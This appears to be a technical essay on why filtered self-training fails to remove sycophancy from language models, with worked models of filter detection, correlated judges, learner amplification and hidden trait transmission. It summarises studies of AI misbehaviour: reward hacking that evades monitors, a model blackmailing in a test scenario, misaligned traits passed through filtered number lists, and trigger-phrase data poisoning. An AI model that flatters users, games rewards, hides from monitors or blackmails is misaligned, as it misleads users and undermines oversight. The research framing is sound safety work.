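Suppose again that a model flatters in 5% of its answers and that the filter wrongly rejects 5% of plain ones. Four-fifths of the flattery is obvious, and the filter rejects 90% of it. The other fifth is subtle, and the filter rejects it at the same 5% rate as plain answers. Out of 10,000 answers, the filter passes 40 of the 400 obviously flattering ones, 95 of the 100 subtly flattering ones and 9,025 of the 9,500 plain ones. Flattery's share falls to 135 in 9,160, or 1.5%.

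The table continues the calculation, assuming that each new model copies its training data exactly, that chance has a negligible effect and that training adds no new flattery. The last two columns show how the filter performed in the round that produced each row.

| | Obvious | Subtle | All flattery | Detection rate | Selection strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.00% | 1.00% | 5.00% | | |
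| After round 1 | 0.44% | 1.04% | 1.47% | 73% | 0.72 |
| After round 2 | 0.05% | 1.04% | 1.09% | 30% | 0.27 |
| After round 3 | 0.005% | 1.04% | 1.05% | 9% | 0.04 |
| After round 4 | 0.0005% | 1.04% | 1.04% | 5% | 0.004 |

The filter doesn't change, but its detection rate falls because more and more of the remaining flattery is too subtle for it to detect. Subtle flattery makes up 20% of all flattery at the start, 70% after one round and 96% after two.

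A short formula gives the speed of this decline. Each form of flattery has its own selection strength, and the odds of flattery as a whole fall by the average strength, weighted by how common each form is. Filtering then changes the weights in favour of the forms it detects least, so that in the next round

new average s = old average s − V/(1 − old average s)

where V is the variance of s among the flattering answers. In the example, s is 0.89 for obvious flattery and 0 for subtle flattery, so V is 0.128 and the average drops by 0.45 after one round. A variance can't be negative, so the average never rises, and it stays level only if the filter detects every remaining form equally well.

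First-round success is therefore a poor guide to later rounds. A developer who assumed that s would stay at 0.72 would expect flattery to fall to 0.12% after three rounds and 0.003% after six. The actual share would still be above 1% at both points. A filter that caught all obvious flattery would bring the share down to 1.04% in one round instead of four, but no lower.

Making the filter slightly better at catching subtle flattery would remove the limit. If it rejected 10% of subtly flattering answers instead of 5%, s for that form would be 0.05 and its odds would halve about every 13 rounds. Six rounds would still only reduce subtle flattery from 1% to about 0.75%.

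Reappearance makes matters worse, because a form that escapes the filter has s = 0 and so never settles at the balance u/s. If training turns one plain answer in 1,000 into flattery each round, and a fifth of that flattery is subtle, obvious flattery settles just below 0.1% while subtle flattery keeps growing, reaching about 2% after 50 rounds. In the extreme case, the data carry a tendency with no visible sign, and a filter that reads the outputs cannot select against it.

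### Recessive alleles

Harmful alleles can also escape selection. Most animals and many plants have two copies of each gene, and a recessive allele affects only individuals that have it in both copies. If such an allele has a frequency of 1% and mating is random, about one individual in 50 carries a single copy, but only one in 10,000 carries two.

Haldane's *A Mathematical Theory of Natural and Artificial Selection* (1924) calculates how much this slows selection. For asexual organisms, Haldane's equation is the same odds rule that applies to a filter. For recessive traits, selection becomes very weak once the trait is rare. Suppose a quarter of a population shows a recessive trait, and in every generation a breeder prevents all individuals with the trait from breeding. The fraction showing it falls to a ninth, then a sixteenth, then a twenty-fifth, and takes 999 generations to reach one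 in a million. Haldane was not surprised that recessive oddities still appeared in domestic breeds.

The balance with mutation changes too. Selection of strength s acts only on individuals with two copies, which make up a fraction q² of the population when the allele's frequency is q. It therefore removes the allele at a rate of about sq², while mutation adds it at a rate of about u. The two cancel when

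q = √(u/s)

Amorim, Gao and colleagues credit this result to Wright in *The population genetics of human disease* (2017). Memorial University's teaching page *Mutation / selection equilibrium* gives a frequency of one in a thousand for a recessive allele that kills anyone with two copies, at a mutation rate of one in a million. If a single copy were enough to kill, the frequency would be one in a million.

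A training loop would behave this way if its filter judged pairs of answers and penalized flattery only when both answers flattered. With the strong filter's s of 0.79 and u at 0.001, flattery would settle at about 3.6%, compared with 0.13% when the filter judges each answer separately. The 3.6% figure assumes that flattery occurs independently in the two answers. If it tended to occur in both, the filter would catch more of it, just as inbreeding exposes recessive alleles by bringing two copies together more often.

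Subtle flattery in the earlier example is even better protected from selection than a recessive allele. An individual sometimes inherits two copies of the allele, which exposes it to selection, but the filter never selects against a subtle answer.

Recent evidence suggests that few human disease alleles are completely hidden from selection. In *Allele frequencies at recessive disease genes are mainly determined by pleiotropic effects*, Judd, Spence and colleagues (2026) examined 796 genes that databases link only to recessive diseases. If selection acted only on people with two damaged copies, it could not push the frequency of damaged copies below the square root of the mutation rate, however deadly the disease. For nearly all the genes, the frequency was below that limit. Judd and colleagues propose that a single damaged copy has slight effects, too small for doctors to call a disease.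 Because people with one copy are so much more common than people with two, this weak selection has the larger total effect. For 73% of the genes, they estimated that at least 90% of selection acts through people with one copy.

Amorim and colleagues had earlier found that many individual lethal mutations were more common than theory predicts, but suspected that the data were biased, because researchers are more likely to discover mutations that happen to be common.

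Over many rounds of training, a filter's slight ability to detect the subtle form of the tendency may matter more than its excellent detection of the obvious form. In runs as short as the published ones, though, that slight ability would make little difference.

### How many errors a checker misses

Dushyant Rajput, Nirdesh Chauhan and Siddharth Kosaraju measured missed errors directly in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (August 2026). They studied a cascade, which saves money by having a cheap model, the student, answer every question and a stronger model check the answers. If the checker rejects an answer, an expensive model answers the question instead. The questions were mathematics problems with known solutions, which the researchers used to count the checker's mistakes. The checker itself saw only the problem and the student's working.

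They first kept GPT-4o mini as the checker and varied the student's size from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. On school-level problems, the checker missed 12% of the smallest student's wrong answers and 55% of the 14-billion-parameter student's. In the filter model, d fell from 0.88 to 0.45. The miss rate appears to level off from 7 billion parameters up, since the differences among the three largest students were within the margin of error.

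Larger students seem to make more convincing mistakes. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 15 models both to answer questions and to check each other's answers, and found that strong models' errors were harder to detect than weak models' errors. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a similar result for advanced mathematics, where all three checkers it compared detected the weakest model's errors most easily. A self-training loop that makes a model more capable could therefore weaken its filter, in addition to the effect of removing the obvious cases first. However, none of these comparisons followed one model through successive rounds.

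On harder problems, with a student of 7 billion parameters, GPT-4o mini missed 42% of wrong answers, while the stronger checkers, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini, missed between 5% and 9%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, which implies that it also rejected roughly 15% of the right ones. In a cascade, each of those mistaken rejections requires an unnecessary answer from the expensive model.

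Over-rejection matters less in filtered self-training, where the developer can generate more answers. GPT-4.1's rates would still give an s of about 0.94. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of mistake by fine-tuning a model on a fixed number of its own solutions to programming problems. Hiding three-quarters of the correct solutions had no measurable effect on later performance. Replacing a quarter of the kept solutions with wrong ones lowered the test score by 1.58 percentage points.

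Rajput and colleagues then added training to the cascade. In each round they fine-tuned the student on a stronger model's corrections of the answers the checker had rejected. With the 7-billion-parameter student and GPT-4o mini as the checker, the apparent error rate of the answers delivered to users, as judged by the checker, stayed near 3% throughout, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. The apparent rate was low because the checker was re-judging answers that it had, for the most part, already approved.

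The training degraded both students, which had 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, whether the teacher came from the student's own model family or another one. With continued training, the students eventually failed every question, partly because they stopped using the required answer format. Each result comes from a single random seed, so the course of the decline could differ in a repeat run, but the gap between 3% and the true rate is much too large to be an accident of the seed.

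### The argument that missed errors persist

Rajput and colleagues also theorize about a loop that did improve the student. They divide the student's error rate into errors the checker detects, D, and errors it misses, M. Training on corrections reduces D by a fraction c in each round, but the missed errors receive no corrections. In the simplest case, D shrinks to zero and M stays where it started, which they call conservation. If a student starts with a 20% error rate and the checker misses a quarter of the errors, the error rate users see would never fall below 5%.

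Two further terms make this more realistic:

D(next) = (1 − c)D

M(next) = M − γ × (fall in D) + αM

The number γ measures spillover, where learning from detected errors also fixes some of the missed ones. The number α measures reinforcement, where training on wrongly accepted answers teaches the student to repeat them. If α is zero, the detected errors, D, eventually fall to zero, and the missed errors fall by a total of γ times D's starting value.

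Filtered self-training trains on accepted answers, so it runs the risk that α represents. The flattery example has neither spillover nor reinforcement, because each model copies its data exactly, but it still shows a weak point in the conservation argument. The filter misses 27% of the flattery in the first round, so under that argument flattery should level off at 27% of 5%, or 1.35%. The share falls to 1.04% because only the forms that the filter misses every time persist. Some of the first-round misses were obvious flattery that passed by chance, and the filter catches answers like them in later rounds.

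Spillover could matter even more. Obvious flattery starts four times as common as subtle flattery, so a γ of 0.25 would be enough to eliminate the subtle kind. A model that learns to stop gushing may also become more willing to criticise, or it may learn to flatter more discreetly. Without an experiment, there is no good way to choose γ or even to be sure that it is positive.

Because none of the real training loops improved the student, the predicted floor has support only from theory and from a synthetic study. In that study, a simple statistical model sorted inputs into ten classes, and the checker approved anything the student said about a fixed 70% of the inputs. Over eight rounds, the error rate of the delivered answers behaved as follows:

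| Training | Starting error | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% |
| Corrections of rejected answers | 33% | 25% |
| Corrections plus accepted answers | 33% | 30% |
| Corrections with a perfect checker | 0% | 0% |

A floor appeared, but it was lower than the 33% that strict conservation predicts. Spillover was large (γ of about 0.83), but training on accepted answers partly cancelled its benefit. Rajput and colleagues acknowledge that the design almost guarantees some floor, because corrections for the unchecked inputs never enter the training data. The study provides little evidence of how high the floor would be in a language model.

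Some real self-training loops improve the model, and one gives rough evidence about faults that its filter ignored. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter model write complete video games from short briefs, and kept only the projects that started without errors. After three rounds, the share of its projects that started had risen from 8.8% to 42.2% on kinds of game it had not trained on. A more lenient check accepted 887 of 888 early projects, although only 73 of those started properly. One round of training on projects that passed the lenient check produced no improvement.

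The stricter check tests whether a game starts, not whether it follows the brief. According to a judge not used in training, the number of projects that did both rose from 5.0 to 14.4 per 100. If the two sets of figures cover comparable projects, the fraction of working games that followed their brief fell from about 57% to 34%. The loop produced more good games, but it improved what the filter checked much faster than what it didn't check. The fall doesn't prove that filtering favoured games that didn't follow their briefs, because the model might also have begun to produce working games for harder briefs, where following every instruction is less likely.

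Missed errors can persist even without retraining. *Verification Mirage* (2026) describes a loop in which models answered questions about medical images and revised their answers over five turns, guided by a verifier. When the first answer was wrong, the verifier had wrongly accepted an answer by the fifth turn in 88% of cases. A redesigned verification procedure cut this to 43%.

### Using several filters

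One remedy is to use two filters and discard any answer that either rejects. How much this helps depends on whether the filters miss the same answers. Suppose a developer adds a second filter to the one in the flattery example, and the new filter also rejects 5% of plain answers, independently of the first.

If the new filter also catches 90% of obvious flattery and only 5% of subtle flattery, one round with both filters has the same effect as two rounds with the original. Flattery falls to 1.09% and then levels off at 1.04% as before. If the new filter instead catches half of each kind, the share falls to 0.78% after one round and 0.15% after three. This second option would look worse on the model's original answers, where it detects 50% of all flattery against 73% for the first. But it is more useful because it catches half of the subtle flattery, which the original filter mostly misses.

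The rule for combining the filters matters too. Suppose the developer used two filters of the original type and one that catches half of everything, and rejected an answer only if at least two of them flagged it. The two similar filters would usually both pass subtle flattery, so the third could not get it rejected, and s would be only 0.04. If the developer instead rejected any answer flagged by either of two different filters, s would be 0.47.

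Most pairs of filters fall somewhere between identical and independent. If each filter misses a fraction m of flattering answers, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the fraction that gets past both is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured such correlations by having language models choose the better of two answers. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between leading models and smaller open-weight models, whose parameters are public, was only 0.07.

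The table applies these correlations to two copies of the strong filter described earlier, each detecting 80% of flattery. The measured correlations cover every kind of judging error, so using them for missed flattery is only an illustration. False alarms are independent except in the last row.

| Correlation of misses | Flattery that passes both filters | Share after one round, from 5% |
|---|---|---|
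| 0 | 4% | 0.23% |
| 0.07 | 5% | 0.30% |
| 0.56 | 13% | 0.75% |
| 1 (same as one filter) | 20% | 1.1% |

With a correlation of 0.56, the second filter still helps, but more than three times as much flattery gets through as with independent filters. If both filters always miss the same kind of flattery, later rounds will not remove it either.

Adding more judges of the same sort brings diminishing returns. Hossain and colleagues built a panel of ten judges from five smaller open models, using two prompts for each. The average correlation between judges was 0.21, so by the design-effect formula the panel was worth about 3.5 independent judges.

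Choosing models from different companies may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more errors if they come from the same developer or have the same underlying architecture, but also if they are more accurate. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, leading judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from a single company. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that ordinary language models' errors are also correlated with those of decision models, a cheaper and faster type of judge. The ordinary models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

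Judges that examine an answer in a different way may do better. *Theoria* (2026) compares a judge that checks an argument one step at a time with two judges that assess the argument as a whole. At least one of the three erred on each of fifteen problems, but all three erred on only two of them. This is encouraging, although fifteen problems are too few to reliably estimate the correlation between the judges' errors.

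The synthetic study by Rajput and colleagues tested the ideal case, in which the checkers' unchecked regions were independent by design. Using four checkers, any of which could reject an answer, reduced the fraction of missed errors from 76% to 40% and the final error rate from 25% to 14%. Checking a random 40% of answers against the truth and training on the errors this uncovered used far fewer resources, but lowered the final error rate only to 22%.

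## How training can pass on a tendency that filtering took out of the data

A filter controls which answers the next model trains on, but not what the model learns from them. In most of the calculations so far, the model is assumed to copy its training data exactly, apart from a small reappearance rate, u. Real models can depart much further from their data. A model may give flattering answers more often than they appear in its training data, and in some experiments a trait has passed from one model to another through data that showed no sign of it.

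### Selection and transmission

The Price equation, which Soubki and colleagues applied to the outputs of a single model, can also separate the filter's effect from the effect of training. Let x be the share of flattering answers before filtering, y the share among the answers the filter keeps, and x′ the new model's share. Then

x′ − x = (y − x) + (x′ − y)

Biologists call the change y − x selection and the change x′ − y transmission. In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, Frank (2025) derives the general form and stresses that it only rearranges the definition of a change in an average. It therefore holds for any learner and no experiment could refute it, but it is useful for showing where a change came from.

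A filter acts only on selection. The strong filter from the earlier examples reduces flattery from 5% of all answers to 1.1% of the kept answers, so selection contributes −3.9 percentage points. If the new model then flatters in 2% of its answers, transmission has added 0.9 points. With a perfect filter, selection would contribute −5 points, the most it can remove, and any flattery in the new model would come from transmission. Transmission includes both the reappearance rate and the old habits that return when a developer restarts from the original model.

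Soubki and colleagues divide the change differently. They count as selection everything a training step does to the probability of each output, including whatever the model generalises from its data, so their transmission term for flattery is zero. Both versions are correct, but theirs cannot show how much of a change the filter caused, so selection here means only the filter's effect.

Their version is useful for finding traits that training reinforces by accident. They sampled answers from a model just before each update, calculated how much the update changed each answer's probability, and checked whether the answers that became more probable showed more of the trait. In the arithmetic experiment described earlier, models learned to follow wrong hints only if their training hints were right often enough. Models whose hints were right 10% or 25% of the time did not learn to do so, and neither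 did models trained without hints. The example question has four options, so a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, and following it earns no extra reward. Averaged over repeated runs, the predicted change in sycophancy was within 0.033 of the measured change, on a scale where 1 roughly means the model always follows the hint.

In a second experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features of a model as it learned to solve word problems. Features associated with correct answers at the start generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers became less active, mostly within the first five updates. Predicted and measured changes correlated at 0.98. The researchers trained only the layers above the one where they measured the features, which ruled out any transmission term. They note that the equation accounts for changes between two existing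 models but doesn't forecast later ones.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, has a similar aim. Its method, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and the researchers tested it on several training pipelines. They predict that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as working out what the grader wants. If that also holds for filtered self-training, adding more kinds of prompt could help flattery spread when the judge scores flattering answers higher on most of them.

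### When the learner amplifies its data

Learner amplification, b, is the proportion by which training raises the odds of a tendency above its odds in the training data. If 2% of the kept answers flatter and the new model flatters in 2.4% of its own, b is about 0.2. The filter multiplies the odds by 1 − s and training multiplies them by 1 + b, so one round multiplies them by

(1 + b)(1 − s)

The tendency grows when this product is above 1, that is, when b exceeds s/(1 − s). For the weak filter (s = 0.0105), an amplification of just over 1% is enough. For the strong filter, training would have to multiply the odds by 4.75.

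The table starts from 5% flattery and leaves out chance and reappearance. All three filters wrongly reject 5% of plain answers.

| Filter | b | After 3 rounds | After 6 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (detects 6%) | 0 | 4.85% | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| Weak | 0.2 | 8.1% | 12.9% | 23% |
| Moderate (detects 24%) | 0 | 2.6% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Moderate | 0.2 | 4.4% | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| Strong (detects 80%) | 0 | 0.05% | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |
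| Strong | 0.2 | 0.08% | 0.001% | below 0.001% |

Amplification matters most for the moderate filter. Without amplification, this filter would almost purge flattery in ten rounds, but with a b of 0.2 it removes only about a third. At that level of amplification, a filter with 5% false alarms has to detect about 21% of flattery to stop it from growing.

Amplification can't create flattery from nothing, because it multiplies whatever is already in the data. Combined with reappearance, though, it raises the level at which flattery settles from u/s to

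u / [1 − (1 + b)(1 − s)]

With u at 0.001, the moderate filter would hold flattery at 0.5% if b were zero and at 2.5% if b were 0.2. The same increase in b would barely change the balance under the strong filter.

The idea that a chain of models amplifies its own biases comes from *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, a 2024 conference paper by Ren, Guo and colleagues. The paper treats repeated self-training as iterated learning, like the chains of learners in the language studies described earlier. A learner brings its own leanings to the evidence, much as a Bayesian reasoner brings a prior, a belief held before seeing the data. Suppose a model's prior favours flattery by a factor of 1.2. Training on one round's answers multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.2. If the next model brings the same prior to the new answers, it multiplies the odds by 1.2 again, although it has no new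 reason to. The prior counts once per round, which is the same as a constant b of 0.2.

Ren and colleagues' experiments used in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) extends the test to fine-tuning on natural language. Each generation passed 50,000 passages to the next, far more than in experiments with human learners. According to the paper, the larger number should slow the amplification of biases but not stop it. These biases include preferences for frequent items and simple patterns. Whether models have a similar bias towards flattery is a separate question.

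Wang (2025), in *Bias Amplification*, studied a bias closer to an unwanted tendency. Over successive rounds, the small language model GPT-2 continued political sentences with an increasingly right-leaning slant. The slant kept growing even when the researchers used methods that reduced model collapse, and different sets of neurons seemed to be responsible for the collapse and the slant. The slant is therefore less likely to be merely a by-product of the model losing variety. But either reappearance or amplification could produce a steady rise.

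A developer could tell the two apart by training on sets with known amounts of flattery. If u is 0.001 and b is 0.2, training sets with 0%, 1% and 4% flattery would produce models that flatter in 0.1%, 1.3% and 4.9% of their answers. The developer could then get u from the clean set's result and b from the other two.

The value of b need not be constant, or even positive. In the earlier example of a learner that sharpens its data, b would be about −0.25 when 5% of answers flatter. But the seven consistency-training methods described earlier all raised sycophancy more often than they lowered it, as a positive b would tend to do.

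### Traits in data that do not show them

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from data that have nothing to do with it, which they called subliminal learning. Anthropic published a summary of the work, and the paper later appeared in *Nature*. A typical experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers give a model a trait, for instance by telling it that it loves owls. This model is the teacher.
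2. The teacher continues lists of numbers.
3. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. The researchers fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists and ask it about its favourite animal.

In the owl experiment, the student was GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. It named the owl 12% of the time before training and more than 60% afterwards. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* describes a student that chose cats and also answered with cat puns.

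Students picked up harmful traits too. One teacher had become broadly misaligned after the researchers trained it to write insecure code. They filtered its number lists and also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers to about 10% of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers. The researchers also tried to detect the traits in the data by asking language models to classify it and by giving it to a model as examples in a prompt, but neither method worked. The Nature Asia press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) concludes that developers need more thorough safety checks.

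In these experiments the whole effect is transmission, and the lists contain no owls for a better filter to remove.

According to Anthropic's summary, this transmission happens only when the teacher and the student share the same base model, meaning the model before fine-tuning. Cloud, Le and colleagues also proved a simplified version of the result, in which the teacher is one small training step away from the student's starting weights. In that case, a small enough step of imitating the teacher on any data moves the student towards it. The numbers seem to carry a pattern that depends on a particular set of weights and that a student with a different base model cannot pick up.

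Filtered self-training meets this condition almost by definition, since every model in the loop descends from the same base. The effect should depend on which model the developer trains. If training continues from the last model, the student starts out identical to its teacher and has nothing to pick up from it, though an old habit can stay in the weights. If the developer restarts from the original model, subliminal learning could bring back habits that earlier rounds had added, which restarting is meant to prevent.

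To extend the filter model, suppose that a fraction h of the difference between the teacher's share of flattering answers and the share in the kept data reaches the student despite the filter. With h at 0.1 and a perfect filter, flattery falls from 5% to 0.5% after one round and 0.05% after two. Hidden transmission slows purging but doesn't prevent it, because each student is cleaner than its teacher and becomes the next teacher. If the teacher stayed the same, every student trained on its perfectly filtered answers would flatter 0.5% of the time, however often the developer repeated the process.

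The size of h for flattery is unknown and may depend on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, the risk is lower in loops that update all the weights. The paper studies open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Researchers have found subliminal learning in several models, including GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B.

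### Reasoning that the filter did not check

Training can also pass on a trait through a visible part of the answer that the filter does not check. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. Reward hacking means earning a high score through a loophole, such as writing a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. The researchers told a model to look for such loopholes, removed every answer that used one, and trained the model on the remaining answers without the instruction. After this training, the model hacked more often than before.

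The filter made no mistakes about outcomes, so its detection rate was 100%. But the reasoning that led to the honest answers contained more mentions of loopholes than usual, and the researchers concluded that the model had learned from this reasoning. A loop that checks only final answers could pass on a tendency in the same way. The experiment probably overstates the risk for an ordinary loop, though, because the instruction made the model think about hacking much more than it otherwise would have. Developers who use a special prompt to get better training answers, and then train without it, come closest to the conditions of the experiment.

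### Three habits that survived filtering

These experiments were designed to show that hidden transmission is possible. Engels and Nanda instead studied habits that a commercial model already had, in Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (June 2026). SFT is supervised fine-tuning, the kind of training that filtered self-training uses. An earlier post from the same team, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties came from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team did not claim that this was true of other models. This finding made Gemini's fine-tuning data an obvious place to remove bad habits, but filtering often worked surprisingly poorly.

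The team studied three habits:

- Negative emotion: the model expresses distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong.
- Date confusion: the model doubts that the year is really 2026 when it summarises recent documents.
- Blackmail: the model threatens someone in a contrived test scenario.

To find the source of each habit, the researchers compared Gemini with Olmo 3, an open model that lacks all three. They took 10,000 prompts from Olmo's training data and fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on them several times, each time with answers from a different teacher. The student showed date confusion and blackmail when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but not when the answers were the original Olmo ones, which two other models had written. When the teachers were Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, the students' scores also tended to follow those of their teachers. By contrast,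 negative emotion fell when the prompts changed, and the choice of teacher made little difference.

Engels and Nanda listed seven possible reasons why filtering failed. The table gives them in plain terms, with what the experiments suggest about date confusion and blackmail.

| Explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Mild examples of the habit pass the filter, and the model generalises from them | Still possible |
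| Subliminal learning | Unlikely, because teacher and student had different starting weights |
| The data lead the model to identify as Gemini, and it adopts the character it associates with that name from pretraining | A simple version is unlikely, because the three habits behaved differently |
| The model infers from the remaining data what sort of assistant it is, and that sort of assistant has the habit | Still possible, with mild support |
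| The prompts leave the right behaviour unclear, so the model falls back on pretraining | Not the main cause, because other answers to the same prompts removed the habit |
| Some prompts cause odd generalisation, whatever the answers are | Not the main cause, for the same reason |
| Pretraining has fixed the habit permanently | Ruled out, because some fine-tuning data removed it |

The mild support comes from mixtures of Gemini and Olmo answers. Date confusion rose smoothly as the proportion of Gemini answers increased, as if each one added a little evidence about the kind of assistant the model should be. Blackmail needed fewer Gemini answers, and increased when they were used for just 89 prompts, all from a safety dataset and all with a refusal from at least one of the two sources. Students also blackmailed more than their teachers did, but were less confused about dates. If students also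 blackmailed more than their teachers did in a self-training loop, h would be above 1, and the habit could grow even with a perfect filter.

### Dropping an answer or replacing it

The most useful result for a developer is that replacing the answers a filter caught worked better than dropping them. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two answers mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's removed the date confusion, even though Gemini had written all the other answers. Dropping the same prompts from the training set had almost no effect. The team found the same contrast for blackmail with 540 prompts that led to role-play. They suspect that Gemini blackmails largely because it readily plays a role, and that students learn this readiness.

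A likely reason for the contrast is that dropping a prompt leaves the model with no example of how to respond to it, so the model generalises from its other answers. Replacing the bad answer gives it an example of what to do instead. In terms of the Price equation, both methods remove the bad answers from the data, but replacement also changes transmission.

Filtered self-training usually falls between removing flattering answers and replacing them with plain ones. If the model writes several answers to each prompt, the filter can discard the flattering ones and keep a plain one, which works like a replacement. This fails most often on the prompts where the habit is strongest. If a proud poet's request draws flattery 95% of the time and the model writes eight answers, there is a 66% chance that all eight flatter and a perfect filter drops the prompt. With 32 answers the chance is 19%. Writing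 extra answers to such prompts, or having a person write a plain one, might therefore do more good than improving the filter.

The Google DeepMind experiments used a single round of training on another model's answers, not a loop, and the researchers call the work an informal update. They also note that a lack of capability may be the only reason Olmo doesn't blackmail. But the contrast between dropping and replacing appeared for two different habits, so it is hard to dismiss as a peculiarity of one test.

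*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) describes a method that keeps the bad answers but controls what the model learns from them. The method adds a separate set of weights to the model. When a monitor flags an answer, training on that answer can change only the added weights, which the developer deletes at the end. In the experiments, the monitor made systematic errors, as real monitors do. Using it as a filter failed to prevent reward hacking, and using it to penalise flagged answers taught models to hack in ways the monitor could not detect. This result is a reason for caution about Soubki and colleagues' suggestion to subtract a penalty from the reward for any unwanted trait. Deleting the added weights reduced or stopped the hacking, and the models kept their improvement on the main task.

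The models ranged from 135 million to 8 billion parameters, and in a further test a 32-billion-parameter model was trained on answers from leading models that contained reward hacking. The method seems to work because the unflagged forms of a behaviour rely on much of the same computation as the flagged forms, so the model stores what it learns about both in the weights that the developer deletes. If subtle flattery shared little computation with gushing praise, deleting those weights would probably remove less of the subtle flattery.

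### Cases where filtering worked

Filtering has worked most clearly when the target was knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. The models did much worse on tests of that knowledge, with no noticeable loss of other abilities. They still lacked the knowledge after up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word pieces) of the kind of text the filter had removed.

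Filtering can probably remove knowledge more easily than flattery. A model can hardly work out a laboratory procedure from texts that leave it out, but it can easily learn to flatter from examples of warmth, agreement and encouragement. The researchers also filtered the data before the model had learned anything. A self-training loop starts with a model that already flatters, so the filter has to counteract a tendency already in the weights.

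In the subliminal learning experiments, filtering the number lists was enough to keep the trait from passing on when the teacher and student had different base models. A developer who suspects hidden transmission could test for it by training a model from another family on the same filtered data. If only the model from the original family picks up the trait, the cause is probably subliminal. If both do, the data probably contain mild examples or some other visible cue.

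### A fixed number of bad examples

The filter model measures a tendency by its share of the data, which implies that 100 bad answers matter less among 100,000 than among 1,000. Work on data poisoning, where an attacker plants documents in a model's training text, suggests that the number can matter more than the share. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted documents that taught a model to write gibberish whenever a certain trigger phrase appeared. About 250 documents were enough at every model size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the planted documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text.

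If flattery worked this way, it would remain a problem in large loops. The strong filter brings flattery down to 0.05% after three rounds, but among 800,000 kept answers that is still about 390 flattering ones.

The comparison is probably too pessimistic for ordinary flattery. The trigger phrase appeared only in the planted documents, so however large the training set was, every example of how to respond to that phrase was a bad one. The 390 flattering answers, by contrast, would be mixed with hundreds of thousands of plain answers to similar prompts, and a model that learns to predict its data should flatter in close to the same proportion of its own answers.

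The result carries over better to a habit that appears only in rare circumstances. Suppose the model flatters only people who mention that they have won a literary prize, and that one prompt in 100,000 mentions this. A set of 800,000 answers to different prompts would then include about eight flattering answers to prizewinners. If the filter removes all eight, the next model's training data will contain no answers to prizewinners at all, flattering or plain. As with the dropped prompts in the Google DeepMind experiments, nothing in the data corrects the habit, and a model that continues training from its predecessor may keep it indefinitely. Adding a few hundred plain answers to prizewinners might remove the habit, but the developer would first have to know that it existed.

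## Telling selection from chance in a training run

Suppose a developer measures flattery before and after one round of filtered training and finds that it fell from 5% to 4.6%. The filter may have caused the drop, but a single comparison can't separate its effect from other possible causes. The test drew only a sample of each model's answers, and the training set was itself a sample. The random seed may also have shifted the result, and training may have changed the model for reasons unrelated to the filter.

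*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) shows how much luck can matter. The researchers gave models a trait, such as sycophancy, in a small first round of fine-tuning, then trained a chain of models, each on the previous one's outputs, with no filter. In a few chains the trait grew by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They then reran those chains from the same first models, with the same settings but new random seeds. The trait grew again in only 43 of 170 reruns, and in only 5 of the 40 that involved sycophancy. When they retrained the first models as well, it grew in 1 of 170. A developer who had run just one of the chains in which the trait first grew could easily have reported a reliable effect.

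### How many outputs a comparison needs

A standard formula gives the number of independent outputs to test from each model. If the true shares are p₁ and p₂, then

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 7.85 comes from the common choices of a 5% significance level and 80% power. With these, the test will show a difference between identical models 5% of the time and detect a real difference of the stated size 80% of the time.

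| Difference to detect | Before | After | Outputs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong filter, one round | 5% | 1.1% | 300 |
| A rare tendency halves | 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| The same, measured by an imperfect judge | 1% | 0.5% | 59,000 |
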